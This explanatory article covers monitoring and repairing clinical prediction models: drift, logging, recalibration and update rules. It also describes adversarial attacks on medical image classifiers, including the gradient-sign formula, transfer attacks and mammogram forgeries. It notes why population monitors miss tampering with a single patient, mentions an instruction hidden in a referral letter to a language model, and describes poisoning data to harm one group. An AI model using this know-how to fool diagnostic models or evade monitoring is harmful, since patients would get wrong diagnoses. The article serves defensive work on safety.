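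In the Boston data, the model predicted death after admission to intensive care. At the lowest simulated success rate, treatment prevented 5% of the deaths that the model correctly predicted. After one round of retraining, the AUROC was 0.74, compared with 0.82 when the model had no effect on care. At a threshold set for 90% sensitivity, specificity was 0.27 instead of 0.44. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk.

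These are large drops for such a small change in treatment, but they also depend on the simulation's assumption about neglect, which was that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly marked as low-risk died because staff paid them less attention. In a group of 10,000 patients with 1,000 deaths, the 5% rate would turn about 45 deaths into survivals, and neglect would turn about 40 survivals into deaths. The deaths from neglect may lower the AUROC more, because they occur among patients who look healthy.

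Acting on one model's predictions can also make the data less reliable for another model. In the Mount Sinai records, Vaid and colleagues simulated the use of a model to prevent kidney injury and some of the deaths that follow it, then trained a second model to predict death. When half of the correctly predicted kidney injuries were prevented, the second model's AUROC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, but its specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54.

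The researchers tried adding an input that recorded whether staff had acted on a patient's prediction, and separately tried removing patients from the training data if staff had acted. In the retraining experiment, these fixes mostly restored the precision-recall measure but not specificity. In the experiment with two models, they made no noticeable difference at high treatment rates. Removing patients also discards many of the high-risk cases most important for training the model.

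### Ways to recover the true accuracy

All the corrections need a record of who received an alert and what staff did next. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems track the patients whose care a prediction has affected, but *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) points out that most UK healthcare settings lack the digital infrastructure to record such interventions.

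If the records are good enough, the team can estimate what would have happened without the model. Ansari and colleagues start with CE, the change the model caused in the overall rate of bad outcomes. They divide CE by the share of patients with an alert, then subtract the result from the observed positive predictive value. In the example, deteriorations fell from 50 to 30 among 1,000 patients, so CE is −2%. With alerts for 10% of patients and an observed value of 20%, the corrected value is 20% − (−2% / 10%) = 40%, which matches the true value.

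The hospital can't observe the 50 deteriorations that would have happened without the model, so it has to estimate CE from the treatment's effect and the change in the share of patients who receive it. Here the treatment lowers recipients' risk by 20 percentage points. If nobody received it before launch and 10% of patients do now, CE is −20% × 10% = −2%.

In simulations, the corrected sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value closely matched the true values. But the method needs a reliable estimate of the treatment's effect, and doctors usually treat sicker patients first, which makes a treatment look less effective than it is. The team has to adjust for every important difference between treated and untreated patients, and no test can prove that it has done so. The method also assumes that the model makes one prediction per patient and influences doctors only through alerts.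 A sepsis score that updates on a screen every 15 minutes meets neither condition. Ansari and colleagues have not yet shown that the correction works in a live hospital.

One CUSUM method uses causal reasoning to detect changes in a model's calibration. In its developers' simulations, the method became less effective as clinicians trusted the model more, which is also when treatment distorts the outcomes most.

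A hold-out set requires fewer assumptions. The hospital hides the score from doctors for some randomly selected patients, then uses those patients' outcomes to measure accuracy or retrain the model. Random selection makes these patients comparable to everyone else, provided that doctors treat them as they would if the model did not exist. Doctors who have learned from the model's alerts may treat them differently.

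The ethical objection to a hold-out set is that its patients lose whatever benefit the model provides. In the example, 5% of patients would deteriorate without the model, so a test that needs 124 patients who deteriorate would require a hold-out set of about 2,480. The model would have flagged 248 patients in that set, and treating them would have prevented about 50 deteriorations.

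## Investigating an alarm and repairing the model

An alarm from a drift monitor or control chart can have many causes that need different repairs, so the team looks for the cause before changing the model. Retraining the model on a broken data feed, for example, would build the fault into the new version. If patients may be in immediate danger, the team can switch the model off before it investigates. It should also save copies of the logs first, because a repair can overwrite evidence. The investigation can begin with the data feed, which is quick to check. The team can then compare the timing of the alarm with known changes, find the affected inputs and patients, estimate the effect on care and consider tampering.

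### A record of every prediction

Most of these steps depend on knowing what the model received and produced at the time. Health-record systems usually log who opened a patient's record, but not how an AI model was used. Noori and colleagues, who described Clalit's new laboratory kit, propose a standard format for this called MedLog. Each time software calls a model, it creates a record with nine fields:

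| Field | Contents |
| --- | --- |
| Header | Event number, time of the call, time the software fetched the inputs |
| Model | Name and version |
| User | The person or program that called the model |
| Target | Usually the patient |
| Inputs | The data or text the model received, or a reference to them |
| Artifacts | Intermediate material, such as documents a language model retrieved |
| Outputs | The score or text meant for staff or patients |
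| Outcomes | What staff did and what happened to the patient, if known |
| Feedback | Users' ratings and comments |

The software sends the first part of the record when the call starts, so a record exists even if the model then crashes. Outcomes and feedback can arrive months later. The researchers tried MedLog on four systems:

| Place | What the system does | Days | Patients | Records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
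| Bern | Warns of circulatory and respiratory failure in intensive care | 114 | 212 | 223,840 |
| Ho Chi Minh City | Estimates tetanus severity from a wearable sensor | 289 | 15 | 3,406 |
| San Diego | Answers questions for sepsis quality reports, using a language model | 89 | 60 | 3,766 |
| New York | Predicts missed appointments | 244 | 791,319 | 2,914,264 |

A log is only useful for investigating the events it covers. In Ho Chi Minh City, the software created a record only when the predicted probability passed 50%, so investigators can't use the log alone to find patients the model missed. MedLog also doesn't cover a doctor's use of a chatbot on a personal phone. The logs need protection too, because an attacker with enough inputs and outputs might be able to copy the model or find out whose data trained it.

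### Ruling out a broken data feed

The team can start with simple counts, such as the number of model calls per day, the share of missing values and the number of impossible values. It can then recalculate a few dozen of the suspicious predictions, each in two ways.

The first way is to run the model on the inputs in the log. If the result differs from the logged output, the hospital may not have been running the version it thought it was. The second is to run the model on values taken directly from the source, such as the laboratory's database. If only this result differs from the logged output, something between the source and the model has lost or altered the data. A new charting form might send a temperature of 38.5°C to the model as 101.3. The team has to use the source values from the time of the original prediction, because later results would also change the output.

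*Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* notes that correcting such technical errors can sometimes restore a model's performance without changing the model.

A feed can also work correctly and still supply old information. The Bern model, BEACON, recalculates each patient's risk every five minutes from the latest available results, however old they are. For patients who went into circulatory failure within eight hours of a prediction, Noori and colleagues found that the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last lactate result was less than two hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old.

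The researchers conclude that the model partly treats a recent test as a sign that doctors are worried. If nobody repeated the test, the score could therefore fall and look like recovery. BEACON's developers had expected some such effect, but an earlier analysis found only a minor one. That analysis left out moments when lactate or blood pressure values were missing, which is when old results matter most. The pilot does not report that a low score harmed anyone, but a doctor reassured by one could have missed that a patient was getting worse.

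### Comparing the timing with known changes

If the feed is sound, the team can compare the timing of the shift with its list of planned changes. The date of the alarm may be misleading, because monitors take time to detect a change. Clalit's laboratories, for example, switched kits in March 2023, but the alarm came in the middle of the year. The team should therefore plot the affected measure and look for the point where it began to move.

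The hospital may also have changed how it uses the model. Vanderbilt's model for suicidal behaviour initially flagged a median of 19 patients for each one who went on to have suicidal thoughts or attempt suicide. This number jumped in February 2021, and the median afterwards was 136. *Open questions and research gaps* reports that the hospital had started applying the model to a much broader group of patients. Among the original patients the number was still 22, so there was little sign that the model had got worse. The hospital still had to decide whether it was worth screening 136 people in the broader group to find one at risk.

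In the last year of monitoring Vanderbilt's readmission model, the ratio of observed to predicted readmissions may have begun to fall. This could mean that care had improved or that the predictions had become too high. A lower ratio may be good news if the hospital uses the model to judge the quality of its care, but the model may need repair if doctors use its predictions to make decisions about patients.

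A large hospital changes something almost every week, so a matching date is weak evidence of a cause. The team can test a suspected cause by working out which cases it should have affected. If new software on one CT scanner caused the shift, only scans from that scanner should have changed. If all the scanners show the same shift, the team has to look for another cause.

### Finding the affected inputs and patients

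The New York pilot monitored an Epic model that predicts whether a patient will miss an appointment. Staff can use the prediction to double-book a slot or phone the patient. The model's AUROC was 0.646, so it ranked patients only moderately well even before the team looked for weak spots.

Noori and colleagues then split the records by time of day. For evening appointments, the model predicted that 31.7% of patients would miss their appointments, but 58.5% did. Evening appointments made up only 0.07% of the records, so this error would barely change the overall figures. The log also recorded the department. Women's health accounted for 42.2% of evening appointments but only 5.9% of the others, which suggests that the model was fitted mostly to a different kind of visit.

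The researchers also matched the records to US National Weather Service reports of heat waves, severe thunderstorms, flash floods and winter storms. On ordinary days, 18.8% of patients missed their appointments. During severe weather, that share averaged 5.46 percentage points higher, and AUROC fell by as much as 0.084, to about 0.56.

The model's 22 inputs describe the appointment and the patient's history, so a storm can change who attends without changing the inputs. This is concept drift, and a monitor that tracks only inputs and predictions would miss it. The drift ends when the weather improves, so warning schedulers on storm days makes more sense than retraining the model on those days.

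For a language model, comparing questions can be more useful than comparing patients. The San Diego system answered each question seven times and used the most common answer. Pairs of answers agreed 95.4% of the time overall, but only 86.4% of the time on whether a patient's notes described an infection. The model can repeat the same mistake seven times, so agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. But a sudden drop in agreement on one question would give staff a reason to check those answers by hand.

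The more ways a team divides its data, the more likely it is to find a difference that is due only to chance. In Bern, the gap in AUROC between men and women for circulatory failure reached 0.311 in one 18-day period and briefly triggered a CUSUM alarm, then shrank. The researchers think small numbers of patients probably caused the spike. The whole pilot included only 64 women. Over the full period the gap was much smaller, with an AUROC of 0.81 for women and 0.87 for men. A team that finds a surprising gap should check it on later patients before changing the model.

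### Estimating the effect on patients

Once the team knows which inputs were wrong, it can correct them and recalculate the predictions, as Clalit did for its laboratory kit. The average change in score matters less than the number of patients whose care would have been different. If treatment starts at a predicted risk of 20%, a correction from 18% to 22% means the patient should have had an alert, but a larger correction from 5% to 12% would not have changed the patient's care.

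This produces a list of patients for clinicians to review. For each missed alert, they can check whether staff found the illness anyway and how long that took. Some patients may still need a test or treatment, so repairing the model isn't enough.

The log can also show how staff respond to alarms. In Bern, doctors ordered a lactate test within four hours of a circulatory alarm 74% of the time, compared with 60% at randomly chosen times without an alarm. The alarms may have prompted the tests, or the doctors may have noticed on their own that the patient was getting worse.

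If alarms do prompt tests, an error in this model could reinforce itself. Fewer alarms would lead to fewer tests, so the lactate results would get older and the predicted risk would fall further. The pilot did not check for this.

### Considering tampering

Tampering can look like either a broken feed or drift, but some checks help to separate them:

| Check | Broken feed | Drift | Tampering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
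| Do the model's inputs match the source? | Often not | Yes | Not if someone altered them on the way, but yes if the source itself was malicious |
| Who is affected? | Patients whose data pass through the feed | Patients who share a scanner, clinic or treatment | Possibly one chosen patient |
| What happened just before? | Often a software change | A change in patients, equipment or care | Possibly an unexplained login or edit |

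Monitors that track whole populations rarely reveal an attack on one patient. Suppose a hospital runs a classifier on 10,000 scans a month, and the predicted risks have a standard deviation of 0.2. The monthly average varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.2 / √10,000 = 0.002. If an attacker lowers one patient's score from 0.9 to 0.1, the average falls by 0.00008, which is 1/25 of that standard deviation. The attacker would have to alter about 75 patients' scores this way to lower the average by three standard deviations, or 0.006. A monitor sensitive enough to detect a change to one patient's score would raise constant false alarms.

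To find an attack that alters images, the team needs records of individual files. The hospital can store a hash, a short code that changes if any part of a file changes, when the scanner produces an image and again when the model receives it. If the two hashes differ, the file changed in between. Ordinary compression or cropping also changes the hash, so the team has to compare hashes taken at the same stage of processing.

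Noori and colleagues recommend references that identify a file by its contents. The Bern log instead stored pointers to cells in a database. If someone later changed a cell, investigators following its pointer could find the new value rather than the one the model used.

Comparing hashes would not reveal an instruction hidden in a referral letter before it arrived, because the hashes would match. Someone has to read the letter, including any text that isn't visible on the page, so the log must keep or point to the full text that the language model received. Reports from clinicians can also reveal an attack. For example, a radiologist might see an obvious tumour in an image that the classifier scored as normal, an error that a monthly average would not show.

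None of this proves intent, because an ordinary software error can also alter a single file. The health record's audit log can show which account changed what and when. If the change remains unexplained, the team should stop using the affected data route and bring in the hospital's security staff.

### Choosing a repair

The team has five main options, which it can combine:

| Option | When it suits | Main weakness |
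| --- | --- | --- |
| Continue with a warning | The error is small or limited to situations that staff can recognize | Staff may overlook the warning |
| Change the alert threshold | The model ranks patients well but raises too many or too few alerts | The risks it displays are still wrong |
| Recalibrate | The model ranks patients well but its risks are consistently too high or too low | The ranking doesn't improve |
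| Retrain | The relation between inputs and outcome has changed | It needs recent outcomes and can create new errors |
| Suspend | Errors could harm patients and there is no quick repair | Patients lose any benefit from the model |

*Open questions and research gaps* points out that licences for commercial models can forbid local recalibration or retraining. In that case, the hospital can add warnings or switch the model off, and perhaps change the threshold, while it presses the vendor for a new version. A regulator may also limit which changes are allowed.

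Some repairs don't change the model. Doctors in Bern had complained of frequent BEACON alarms just after admission, and 16.5% of all logged alarms came in a patient's first hour, which was only about 1% of the average monitoring time of about 88 hours. Alarm rates in that hour were similar in patients who later went into circulatory or respiratory failure and in those who stayed stable, and doctors were usually already paying close attention then. The hospital therefore stopped sending doctors alarms from the first hour.

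The rule reduced interruptions, but Noori and colleagues don't report what happened to patients afterwards, so it is unknown whether the change improved care or whether doctors missed a useful early alarm.

### Recalibrating predicted risks

Recalibration corrects the predicted risks without changing how the model combines its inputs. Suppose that a group of patients had a predicted risk of 20%, but only 10% had the event. The predicted odds were 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25, and the observed odds were 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.111. The simplest correction multiplies every patient's odds by 0.111 / 0.25 = 0.44:

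| Old prediction | Old odds | New odds | New prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.053 | 0.023 | 2% |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.111 | 10% |
| 50% | 1 | 0.444 | 31% |
| 80% | 4 | 1.778 | 64% |

The correction uses odds because a change in prevalence multiplies every patient's odds of disease by the same factor, provided that patients with and without the disease look the same as before. Multiplying each patient's predicted odds by that factor therefore corrects the predictions.

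A hospital could also raise its threshold instead of recalibrating the model. The correction turns an old prediction of 36% into a new one of 20%, so if a hospital treats at 20%, raising the threshold to 36% on the old model would produce alerts for exactly the same patients. But a doctor who read the score itself would still see a risk that was too high.

One factor may not correct both high and low predictions. The team should check patients at several levels of risk. In this example, about 31% of the patients with an old prediction of 50% should have had the event. If the share is very different, the team can use a correction with two numbers:

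ln(new odds) = a + b × ln(old odds)

The term a moves all the predictions up or down, and b changes how far apart they are. In the first example, a is ln(0.44), or about −0.81, and b is 1. One of the ward models that Kopanitsa followed ended with a calibration slope of 0.71, which means its predictions had become too extreme. Setting b to 0.71 and a to zero changes a prediction of 90% to 83% and one of 10% to 17%.

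The correction's reliability depends on how many outcomes it is based on. If the 10% comes from 10 events among 100 patients, the true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 18%, and the correct factor from 0.21 to 0.85. With 100 events among 1,000 patients, the range for the factor narrows to between 0.36 and 0.55. The team should also test the new predictions on patients whose outcomes it did not use to calculate the correction.

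### When recalibration isn't enough

Recalibration leaves patients in the same order of risk, so it can't improve AUROC. If a model no longer receives a useful diagnosis code, it may give the same score to patients with and without the disease, and no correction to that score can separate them. The team has to restore the missing input or refit the model with a replacement for it.

Recalibration also fails when the error differs between groups. Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk for every patient. Half of them take a new drug and have a true risk of 5%, while the other half have a true risk of 15%. The average risk is 10%, so recalibration lowers every prediction to 10%, which is too high for the patients on the drug and too low for the rest. If treatment starts at 12%, the patients with a 15% risk now go untreated, although they would have been treated before the recalibration. The team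 needs to refit the model with the drug as an input.

Repairing a model sometimes requires data from kinds of patients missing from its training data. In Ho Chi Minh City, alerts stayed frequent while patients were recovering from tetanus. Two of the model's three tetanus training datasets, with more than 70% of the patients, covered only the first five days in hospital, so the model was trained on few recovering patients. A higher threshold would reduce false alerts during recovery, but it could also suppress true alerts when patients got worse. Noori and colleagues offer the missing data as one possible explanation, and the pilot had only 15 patients. To find out whether retraining helps, the team would have to collect data from recovering patients.

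Retraining has its own risks. In the Toronto simulations, longer training on recent patients made the model lose what it had learned from earlier patients. If treatment has prevented some of the outcomes, a retrained model may also learn to rate high-risk patients as low-risk. The team should therefore test the new version on data from a later period than its training data, and run it for a while without showing staff the results. Bern tested BEACON this way after the hospital changed its data system in 2024.

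### When to suspend a model

Suspending a model that was helping can harm patients. The model in the earlier example flagged 100 of every 1,000 patients, and treatment prevented 20 of the 40 deteriorations among them. Switching it off could lead to 20 more deteriorations per 1,000 patients, or fewer if staff notice some of the patients themselves. Staff who rely on the alerts may need time to resume their old checks.

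Now suppose that drift makes the model worse. It still flags 100 patients, but only 10 would deteriorate, so treatment prevents 5 deteriorations and 90 patients receive it needlessly. Whether this is still worthwhile depends on how harmful the treatment is. If clinicians would accept 20 needless treatments to prevent one deterioration, each needless treatment counts as 1/20 of a deterioration:

- Before the drift: 20 − 60/20 = 17
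- After the drift: 5 − 90/20 = 0.5

By this calculation, the model is now barely better than having none. It could be worse than none, since the calculation leaves out patients whom staff watch less closely because they have no alert.

It is easier to agree on criteria for suspension before an alarm than during one. A hospital could decide to suspend a model in any of these situations:

- Important inputs are wrong or missing, and staff can't tell which predictions are affected.
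- Someone may have tampered with the data or the model, and the team doesn't know how many patients this affects.
- There is good evidence that sensitivity or positive predictive value has fallen below the agreed minimum.
- Predictions have become much worse for one group, and the hospital can't switch the model off for that group alone.

Hospitals have no agreed guidance on when a growing difference between groups justifies a pause, an unsolved problem listed in *Open questions and research gaps*. The urgency also depends on how staff use the model. A faulty sepsis alert can harm a patient within hours, while a list of patients for nursing visits over the next six months leaves more time to investigate.

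Going back to the previous version helps if an update caused the problem, but if the patients or equipment have changed, the old version will receive the same unfamiliar data. If the hospital suspends the model, it has to tell staff, who might otherwise take the absence of an alert as a sign that a patient is safe. The suspension can make the repair easier because new outcomes no longer depend on treatment that the model prompted.

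### How an update can cause new errors

An update can improve a model's overall performance and still harm a smaller group of patients. Suppose a model makes errors for 10% of patients in both a group of 900 and a group of 100. After retraining, the rate falls to 7% in the larger group but rises to 25% in the smaller one. The overall rate drops to 8.8%, although the smaller group now has two and a half times as many errors. The team should compare the two versions within each important group before releasing the new one.

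Clinicians also get used to a particular version of the model. A nurse may have learned that a score of 60 usually means trouble, or that the model tends to exaggerate the risk of patients on dialysis. If an update changes what a score of 60 means, or shifts the errors to patients the model used to score reliably, that experience becomes misleading.

Staff therefore need to know what has changed. The American College of Surgeons' surgical risk calculator displays a banner that announces recent updates, prepares users for any noticeable differences in predictions and asks for feedback. *Open questions and research gaps* suggests that a major revision, or the return of a suspended model, may need more explanation than a banner can give. It also notes that users may spot a failing tool before the monitors do, so a hospital needs a way for them to report problems.

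### AEGIS, a set of rules for releasing updates

In *AEGIS*, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) at Karolinska Institutet in Sweden tried to turn decisions about updates into fixed rules. Each time new data arrive, their system separately checks whether a newly trained model is fit for release and whether the model in use is still safe. *npj Digital Medicine* published the work in October 2026, but the results below come from the March 2026 preprint. In Newsbeast's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στα νοσοκομεία*, Farhad Abtahi, the corresponding author, says that most medical AI devices are "locked" after approval, so each improvement requires retraining and validation.

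AEGIS tests every new model on the same "golden" set of patients, whose data it never uses for training. It also tests on each new batch of patients before adding the batch to the training data. In the sepsis experiment, the software went through these rules in order and stopped at the first that applied:

1. Reject the new model if its sensitivity is below 0.65.
2. Send it for clinical review if its sensitivity is below 0.66, its specificity is below 0.60, or its sensitivity is more than 0.015 below that of the first approved model.
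3. Approve it with extra monitoring if between 30% and 70% of the monitored inputs have shifted, or if checks on fairness or explainability raise concerns.
4. Otherwise, approve it.

A separate alarm goes off if the model already in use has a sensitivity on the new batch that is below 0.65 or clearly lower than on the golden set, or if more than 90% of the inputs have shifted. The software can therefore approve a new model and raise an alarm about the old one at the same time. If it rejects the new model and raises an alarm, the hospital has no safe replacement and has to consider suspending the old one.

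These rules leave a gap. If 80% of the inputs have shifted, that is too many for the third rule to apply but too few to trigger the alarm. Unless another check fails, the new model gets ordinary approval and nobody receives a warning.

The sepsis experiment used records of 20,336 patients from one hospital, with 4,067 of them in the golden set. The first six rounds used ordinary data. The researchers designed the last five to trigger particular decisions:

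| Round | New data | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC | Decision | Alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | First training set | 0.723 | 0.933 | 0.922 | Approve | No |
| 1–5 | More patients from the same hospital | 0.742–0.753 | 0.926–0.932 | 0.922–0.924 | Approve | No |
| 6 | Half from a second hospital | 0.809 | 0.881 | 0.922 | Approve with extra monitoring | No |
| 7 | 3,000 ordinary records | 0.702 | 0.950 | 0.922 | Clinical review | No |
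| 8 | 100 records with extreme values | 0.697 | 0.956 | 0.920 | Approve | Yes |
| 9 | 3,000 ordinary records | 0.824 | 0.856 | 0.919 | Approve | No |
| 10 | 25,000 corrupted records | 0.428 | 0.999 | 0.912 | Reject | Yes |

The decision in round 8 breaks the paper's own rules. The new model's sensitivity was 0.026 below that of the first approved model, more than the permitted 0.015, so it should have gone to clinical review. The round 7 model went to review with a smaller drop of 0.021.

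The round 9 model might have caused trouble on a ward because it would raise more false alerts than the first model. The share of patients without sepsis who would get an alert rose from 6.7% to 14.4%. If 8.8% of patients have sepsis, as in the first training set, positive predictive value would fall from 51% to 36%. The model still received unconditional approval under the rules because its specificity was well above the minimum of 0.60. A hospital that adopted these rules would also need a limit on the increase in false alerts.

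In round 10, sensitivity collapsed but AUROC barely changed. The model still ranked patients well, but the software had set its alert threshold using corrupted labels, which probably made the threshold far too high. The software rejected the model but kept the corrupted records, which now made up more than half of the training data. Under AEGIS, experts are supposed to check new data before training, but in this experiment every batch went into the training set whatever the decision. A hospital would have to remove the bad batch before retraining the model.

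The sepsis model also had an easier task than a real early-warning system, because its inputs summarized each patient's whole stay in intensive care and could include measurements taken after sepsis began. Afdideh and colleagues present the experiment as a test of the rules, not of the model's clinical value.

A second experiment used real differences between patients. The model outlined brain tumours on MRI scans, and the researchers scored it by how closely its outline overlapped with an expert's, where 1 is a perfect match. The golden set contained 200 patients who had already been treated. The researchers first trained the model on other treated patients, then gradually added 1,251 scans taken before surgery.

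With the first 200 of these added, the score on the golden set was 0.742. As the rest were added, it fell to 0.698, while the score on new batches of scans from before surgery rose from 0.836 to as high as 0.931. A team that looked only at the latest patients would have thought the model was improving. AEGIS rejected all five later versions because they did worse on treated patients than the last approved version, although all five scored above the minimum of 0.676.

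Part of the decline could be chance. Scores varied between patients with a standard deviation of more than 0.3, so the average of 200 patients has a standard error of about 0.02. The paper recommends confidence intervals for samples smaller than about 500, but this experiment compared the averages directly. The rule can also become too strict over time. If an approved model scores high partly by luck, later models that are just as good may fail to match it.

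AEGIS does not look for deliberate attacks. Afdideh and colleagues warn that poisoned data could make predictions worse for one group of patients without changing the overall performance figures. They suggest running older, validated versions of the model in the background and comparing their predictions with the current model's. A sudden rise in disagreement about one group would be a reason to inspect the new training data. They have not yet tested this approach against realistic poisoning.

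## Testing image models against deliberately altered inputs

Monitoring can miss a single altered scan, so a hospital has to find out beforehand how easily an alteration could mislead its image models. A team can copy old scans with known diagnoses, alter the copies, and count how many of the model's answers become wrong. The team works outside the live system so that no altered image can end up in a patient's record.

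An attacker can add a pattern too faint for a person to see, add or remove a tumour, or invent an entire X-ray. Only the faint pattern exploits a weakness in the model. The other two can also mislead a radiologist, so making the model more robust won't solve that problem.

### Why tiny changes can reverse a classification

A faint pattern can change a model's answer because an image has so many pixels. A simple classifier might multiply each pixel's brightness by a weight and add up the results. The total is a score in logits, the natural logarithm of the odds of disease. Suppose the image has 50,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, and the weights have an average absolute value of 0.004.

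Now someone brightens every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and darkens every pixel that has a negative weight by 0.01. On an ordinary screen with 256 grey levels, this is a change of two or three levels. Each pixel adds only about 0.00004 to the score, but all of them push it the same way:

50,000 × 0.004 × 0.01 = 2 logits

Raising a model's output by two logits multiplies the predicted odds by about 7.4. A predicted risk of 27% (odds of 0.37) would become 73% (odds of 2.7). Lowering the output by two logits would reduce a predicted risk of 73% to 27%.

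Random noise of the same size barely changes the score, because about half the pixel changes raise it and the rest lower it. If all the weights have the same size, the typical shift is 0.01 × 0.004 × √50,000, or about 0.009 logits, which moves a risk of 27% by about 0.2 percentage points. A model can therefore work well on images from a noisy scanner and still be easy to attack.

The general formula is

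x' = x + ε·sign(gradient of the loss)

where x is the original image, x' is the altered one and ε is the size of the change to each pixel. The loss measures how wrong the model's answer is. Its gradient shows, for each pixel, whether more brightness would make the answer more or less wrong, and the sign keeps only that direction. In the simple classifier, the directions come straight from the weights.

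Image models in hospitals are usually deep neural networks, which are not linear overall but contain many parts that are linear over short distances. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) reports that researchers generally attribute adversarial examples to these parts, and adds that overfitting and incomplete training are not the cause. High accuracy on ordinary images therefore does not show that a model will be accurate on altered ones.

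### The Harvard experiments and the argument about billing fraud

The Harvard-led team built three classifiers from public data, one to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, one to detect a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) in chest X-rays, and one to detect melanoma in skin photographs. It then attacked them with imperceptible changes to the images and with visible patches, which cover part of the image like a sticker. As a control, it tried ordinary patches made from real images.

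| Accuracy on test images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Imperceptible change, attacker has the model | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Imperceptible change, attacker has a similar model | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Designed patch, attacker has the model | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary patch | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

An attacker with full access to a model made it misclassify every test image, with an average confidence of 100%. The attack was less effective on skin and chest images when the attacker had only a similar model, but the target model's accuracy was still far lower than on unaltered images.

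The ordinary patch did more damage than the drop in accuracy suggests. On chest X-rays, accuracy fell by less than three points, but AUROC fell from 0.937 to 0.539, barely above chance. Most of the test images probably showed no pneumothorax, so a model could be right most of the time by almost never reporting one. A hospital that tests its own model should therefore check sensitivity and specificity separately.

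Finlayson and colleagues thought money was the most likely motive. US insurers already require particular tests to prove a diagnosis before they pay, and the researchers expected insurers to start requiring confirmation by an algorithm. The researchers cite a Florida dermatologist who was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary operations. If an insurer had required a model to confirm each diagnosis from a photograph, a doctor like him could have altered the photographs. He could also have chosen borderline cases, which would have made the fraud very hard for a human reviewer to detect.

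An insurer could also alter mildly abnormal images to avoid paying for surgery, and a drug company could make tumours appear to shrink in a trial. The researchers present all of these examples as hypothetical. Their experiments showed that the classifiers were vulnerable, but did not show that anyone had committed such fraud. They attacked models they had built themselves rather than commercial products.

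### Attacks that transfer from one model to another

An outside attacker usually can't look inside a hospital's model, but can alter images until they mislead a substitute model and hope they also mislead the real one. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial attack vulnerability of medical image analysis systems*, studied when such attacks transfer. They used retinal photographs, chest X-rays and microscope images of lymph nodes that might contain breast cancer.

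The team varied how much the substitute resembled the target. The two models could have the same network design or different ones, and could learn from the same patients or different ones. Some models were also pre-trained, meaning they had already learned to classify everyday photographs from a collection called ImageNet. Pre-training often helps when there are few medical images to learn from.

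Each pixel could change by at most 1% of the brightness range, the same proportion as in the linear example. The figures are AUROCs, averaged over two attack methods and two network designs:

| Target and substitute | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-trained, no attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Both pre-trained, same design | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Both pre-trained, different designs | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
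| Not pre-trained, no attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same design, same patients | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same design, different patients | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Different designs, different and fewer patients | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

An AUROC of 0.00 means the model ranked every patient with the disease below every patient without it. This happened with the retinal images when the substitute and target models had the same design and pre-training. When the target was not pre-trained and the substitute had little in common with it, AUROC fell only from 0.86 to 0.80.

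The researchers tested whether the damage came from the pattern of pixel changes or from noise in general. They shuffled the changes to random positions, which kept their size but destroyed the pattern. At the 1% limit, AUROC then stayed within 0.01 of its normal value for all three kinds of image.

Pre-training made attacks designed on one model more likely to fool another for retinal photographs and chest X-rays. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that pre-trained networks retain some features learned from everyday photographs, so their boundaries between healthy and diseased images are similar. For lymph node images, where pre-training hadn't improved accuracy, models of the same design were more vulnerable when trained from scratch.

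Researchers disagree about whether medical models are unusually easy to attack. Bortsova and colleagues cite earlier research that concluded they are, because very small changes to an image were enough for an attack to succeed when the attacker had the model. In their own tests, which used a substitute model to create the attacks, the changes often became visible before they did the most damage. Both findings can be true because they apply to attackers with different knowledge.

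The researchers recommend that developers of at-risk models use private training data, avoid standard designs and pre-training where possible, and keep design details confidential, while still publishing how they evaluated the model. However, pre-training raised the retinal model's AUROC from 0.86 to 0.94, so giving it up would make the model worse for every patient, even when nobody attacks it. The researchers acknowledge this and advise against such measures if they would significantly reduce accuracy.

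Poor models can also look robust because they have little accuracy to lose. One group of retinal models, trained on about a tenth as many patients and without pre-training, had an AUROC of only 0.61 without an attack and 0.60 under attack.

### Mammograms with cancers added or removed

*A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* changed what the images showed instead of adding faint noise. Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh trained software to insert cancerous tissue into normal mammograms and remove it from those of women with cancer. They then tested a cancer classifier with an AUROC of 0.82 on the altered images.

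The classifier had correctly labeled 44 of 74 images with cancer as positive. After the software removed the cancers from those 44 images, the classifier labeled 42 of them negative. It had also correctly labeled 319 images without cancer as negative, but it labeled 209 of them positive after the software inserted a cancer into each. Altogether, 251 of the 363 altered images (69.1%) produced a wrong diagnosis.

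That figure measures how convincing the forgeries were more than how fragile the model was. If the software removes every sign of a tumour, a classifier that reports no tumour has read the image correctly, even though the patient has one. Better training can't fix this, because the information is no longer in the image.

Five breast-imaging specialists also tried to tell real mammograms from altered ones. They judged 436 images, half of them altered, then studied 100 examples that showed the original, the altered version and the difference side by side. Afterwards they judged another 440 images.

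| Years of experience | Altered images recognized, before and after training | Real images recognized, before and after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 | 29%, 30% | 94%, 85% |
| 13 | 51%, 65% | 65%, 49% |
| 12 | 35%, 51% | 100%, 97% |
| 7 | 71%, 70% | 94%, 95% |
| Less than 1 | 44%, 27% | 61%, 65% |

Training clearly helped two radiologists recognize altered images, but one of them also doubted many more real ones afterward. The least experienced reader got worse at recognizing altered images. Experience alone didn't explain the differences, since one of the two most experienced readers found the fewest altered images before training.

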